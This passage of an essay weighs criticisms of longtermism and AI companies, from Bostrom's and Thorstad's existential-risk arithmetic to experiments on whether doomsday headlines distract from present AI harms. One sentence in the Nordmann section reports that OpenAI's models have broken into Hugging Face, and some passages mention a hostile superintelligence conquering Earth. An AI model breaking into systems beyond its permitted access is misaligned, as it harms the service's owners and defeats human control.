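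Selection best explains this pattern, and its effect can be very strong. Suppose 1,000 people want to start AI companies, and half of them sincerely expect AI to transform the world within ten years. If investors fund 40% of these believers and 5% of the others, 200 believers and 25 doubters get money, so 89% of the funded founders are believers. Now suppose half of the 200 believers would stop if their models looked dangerous, even if their competitors did not. If the next investors fund only 20% of that half and 80% of the other, 100 believers remain in business, and 80 of them would carry on despite the danger.

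Competition lets the surviving companies sincerely argue that they should continue because someone less careful would build the technology first if they stopped. Altman made this argument to Musk about Google, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for building the technology it fears. The argument may be correct, but investors would reward it either way, so its popularity among the heads of AI companies is weak evidence that it is true.

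Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon is the best evidence that selection isn't all-powerful, since the company kept a principle that was expensive to keep. Deciding whether to release its strongest models will be a harder test. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. If either company kept its best model off the market for a year while a rival sold one just as good, that would show that money has much less power over these beliefs than critics suppose.

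## Whether far-future promises crowd out present problems

Even a sincere belief can do harm if it draws money and attention away from people who need help now. Critics level this charge mainly at longtermism, the L in TESCREAL, because counting all the people who might live in the future can make almost any present problem look small.

In a classic calculation, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. Bostrom assumed 10¹³ stars, each of which could power computers that do 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷, so the stars could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Even if he counted only people with biological bodies,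 ten billion to a star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Although this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom concluded that someone who counts all possible future lives should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom made an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive. They have a reason to hurry, because today's people will die of old age unless the technology arrives in time.

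### A huge number times a tiny chance

Bostrom later used more cautious figures, which Thorstad quotes and disputes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom put the number of future lives at 10¹⁶ or more, leaving out space settlement and simulated minds. He then supposed that somebody could cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million. The table compares that reduction with saving a million people for certain.

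| Option | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Save a million people now | 1,000,000 × 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million | 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ | 100,000,000 |
| The same project, if its effect is a thousand times smaller | 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹¹ | 100,000 |

If the project has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, it is a hundred times better than saving a million people, but if the chance is one in 100 billion, it is ten times worse. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these odds, because there is no record of similar projects that did or didn't prevent extinction.

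Becker complains, in a passage Karpf quotes, that longtermists' estimates of these probabilities are "based on very little". Karpf says more bluntly that they are made up. With the 10⁵² future people Becker mentions, a project would need only one chance in 10⁴⁶ of saving them to match saving a million people for certain. Masrani, in *Against longtermism*, fears that anyone can use this reasoning to take money from any charity by fiddling with the numbers. A safeguard would be hard to design, since imagining more future people can always make up for a smaller chance of saving them.

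Many longtermists also reject bets on minuscule chances. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls people who make such bets about the far future "very silly", but denies that the case for worrying about AI depends on one. Pascal argued that it is worth betting on God, however unlikely God is, because the reward in heaven would be infinite. Ord, by contrast, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, where an existential catastrophe is one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

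Reducing such a risk would also protect people alive today. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 82,000 lives in expectation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that charities handing out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000. A project that achieved this cut for less than about $400 million would therefore save more lives per dollar than the nets in expectation, without counting anyone in the future.

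This is the longtermists' best reply, but it answers only part of the objection, because a risk can be large while the effect of any one grant on it is tiny or unknown. People still argue, for example, about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI reduced the danger or sped up the race to build advanced AI.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad has another objection, which holds even if the risk is large. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives:

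V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk per century, r, is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to four and a half. If r is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, and the same halving raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century, because people who survive this century's dangers still face the next century's.

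So anyone who thinks that the risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value must also believe that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
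|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving. The second is almost certain to die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but doesn't explain how this would reduce the risk by so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety research can produce dangerous technology too.

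Settling other planets is the most concrete proposal. Thorstad accepts that it would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence that had conquered Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

*Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) answers that not every settlement has to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might cut off communication to keep out hostile AI and dangerous ideas. A reader of *More Everything Forever*, Del Río Rodríguez's review of Becker, makes a similar point about the number of settlements. If ten self-sufficient settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

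The assumption that the risks are independent matters a great deal. If there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that reached every settlement, the total risk could never fall below 1%, and the gain would be no more than in the first row of the table. Isolation would make such a disaster less likely, but it would also make it harder for survivors to resettle lost places. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* thinks, as Hassabis does, that a hostile AI could follow people into space. All this assumes that self-sufficient settlements are possible, and they are unlikely to exist soon.

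Thorstad's paper leaves out AI, which is a serious gap. Rendall argues in his second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, that superintelligence may be a danger people face only once, and that a friendly superintelligence might then remove the other dangers. Thorstad, whom Becker quotes, finds the idea that a superintelligence could foresee and prevent nearly every future risk "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". If Rendall is right, the astronomical figures depend on a machine that keeps humanity safe more or less forever, which is very close to what Becker means by technological salvation.

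Longtermists can reply that they don't have to be sure of this, because a one-in-ten chance of a gain worth 160 centuries is still worth 16. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) also rejects Thorstad's corrections. The same blogger has argued that even a one-in-10,000 chance of a future with 10⁵² happy people leaves 10⁴⁸ in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but the result again depends on a probability nobody knows how to estimate.

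### From "if" to "then"

Writing about the ethics of nanotechnology in *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described how people can come to treat an imagined future as a present concern without any arithmetic. They begin with a possibility, such as "if we could stop ageing", continue with a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end of the sentence are treating the possibility as a fact.

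His clearest example is immortality. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That question is reasonable in an imaginary situation, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Andreessen's remark that slowing AI down is "a form of murder" has the same structure.

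Nordmann thinks this does harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for technologies that are already changing lives. In Soft Machines, Jones applies the argument to the rationalists and their extreme scenarios. Nordmann doesn't object to every warning about the future. He points out that people who say the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues go on to examine the "if", asking whether warming will continue and how to stop it.

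Two of Nordmann's own examples have turned out very differently. One was that if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, then people should prepare for an age of abundance. Nineteen years later, little has happened that would require such preparation. The other was that if machines might act more and more independently, then lawmakers should decide how to hold them responsible. That is a practical question now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. Nordmann was right that people should examine the "if" first, but they can't assume that the possibility will stay remote.

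### What Becker and his reviewers say about the climate

Becker's main example of a neglected present problem is climate change. He writes that Ord and William MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on what extreme warming would do to civilisation. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000 over the next century, compared with one in ten for AI. In Farrell's summary, Ord and MacAskill treat a hotter Earth as a "minor speed bump" in human history.

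Del Río Rodríguez replies that most climate scientists don't predict human extinction, even at extreme temperatures. One of his readers checked Becker's notes and found an article by Torres and a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book, but no survey of scientific opinion.

Neither source establishes a mainstream view that contradicts Ord and MacAskill. Torres consulted climate researchers but chose whom to ask. On the article's page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), a critic replies that many people will die, but that the scientific consensus is against predictions of extinction. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, by the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), quotes a passage from MacAskill that is less dismissive than Farrell's summary suggests. In it, MacAskill calls the harm that seven to ten degrees of warming would do to poor countries "a colossal injustice".

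But the same passage partly supports Becker. MacAskill admits that most research covers warming of less than five degrees and that "we just do not know" what a world more than seven degrees warmer would be like. He then says it is hard to see how such warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. This is weak reassurance, since it may be hard to see only because few people have looked. The scholarly review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* also accuses him of overstating his claims on technical subjects, including climate.

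The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Becker writes about damage to civilisation and his critics mostly reply about extinction. They also differ over how likely extreme warming is. *Climate change and longtermism*, a report from the longtermist side, puts the most likely warming at about 2.7 °C, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. It estimates that burning all the fossil fuels would most likely cause 7 °C of warming.

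Becker's stronger complaint is that once people call a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic. As another of Del Río Rodríguez's readers points out, a disaster that people survive may still reduce their chance of a good long-term future. If it did a tenth as much damage to that chance as extinction would, and were ten times as likely, it would deserve equal concern.

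A clearer case of a promise displacing a present problem comes from outside longtermism. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than limit AI because of it. He was using the hope that AI would solve the problem as a reason to accept higher energy use now.

### What people worry about

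In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this. Both sides were guessing about how readers respond to talk of an AI doomsday, but researchers can test that.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

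The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected their views of immediate harms.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (+0.18 out of 5) |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | They seemed less serious (−0.42 out of 10) but more likely (+0.36) |
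| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No reliable change |

Only the 0.42-point fall supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In all the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

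Talk of extinction may not distract people from AI's present harms because, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues, different fears about AI reinforce each other. Another possible explanation is that such talk doesn't move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

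The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show how years of such headlines affect people or how a foundation divides its budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

### Money, laws and researchers' time

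Thorstad says that longtermism has drawn donations away from global health, but gives no figures. The most suggestive figures come from Open Philanthropy, which has funded both causes. It gave $350 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2022, then planned to give an average of $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Crowding out may not explain this cut, because the foundation's grants for AI safety came to only about $46 million in 2023, far less than the amount cut, and the fortune behind it had shrunk along with Meta's share price.

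Governments control far larger sums. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, which had been spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Musk, who helped close it, had called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". But he attacked the agency as wasteful and criminal, not as a distraction from the far future, so its closure is poor evidence against longtermism.

Lawmakers still pay most attention to present uses of AI. American states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and only a handful dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. California's governor signed one of these and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots. Britain provides some evidence that distant dangers do crowd out present problems. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said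 the institute would not focus on bias. The new priorities included crime and cyberattacks as well as more distant dangers, so extinction was not the only concern competing with bias.

The evidence for crowding out is strongest in research. Ilan Strauss and colleagues, whose work Farrell cites, examined 1,178 papers from 2020 to early 2025 on the safety and reliability of generative AI. They found that the leading companies were focusing more on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. Farrell adds that Google DeepMind's papers alone receive more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined, so the companies' choices affect the whole field. Fear of catastrophe may explain part of the change, but alignment research also makes products more useful, and a company has little commercial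 reason to publish evidence that products it already sells cause harm.

The number of people working full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI is still small, at about 1,100 according to one 2025 estimate. Even if all of them would otherwise have studied bias or labour conditions, most AI researchers would still be working on neither.

To measure crowding out properly, researchers would have to follow the same donors, legislators and scientists over several years and compare them with similar people who had less contact with longtermist ideas. They could sort grants by purpose, count the hours that committees spend on each kind of risk, and ask scientists what they would have worked on otherwise. Sudden changes in funding would be especially useful to study. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had planned to give at least $100 million in 2022, mostly to longtermist projects, before it collapsed.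 Researchers could check whether people who lost its funding moved into global health or found other longtermist donors.

Anthropic's stock market listing is a change in the opposite direction. Its founders, who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their grants will show how much they are willing to spend on present problems such as malaria.
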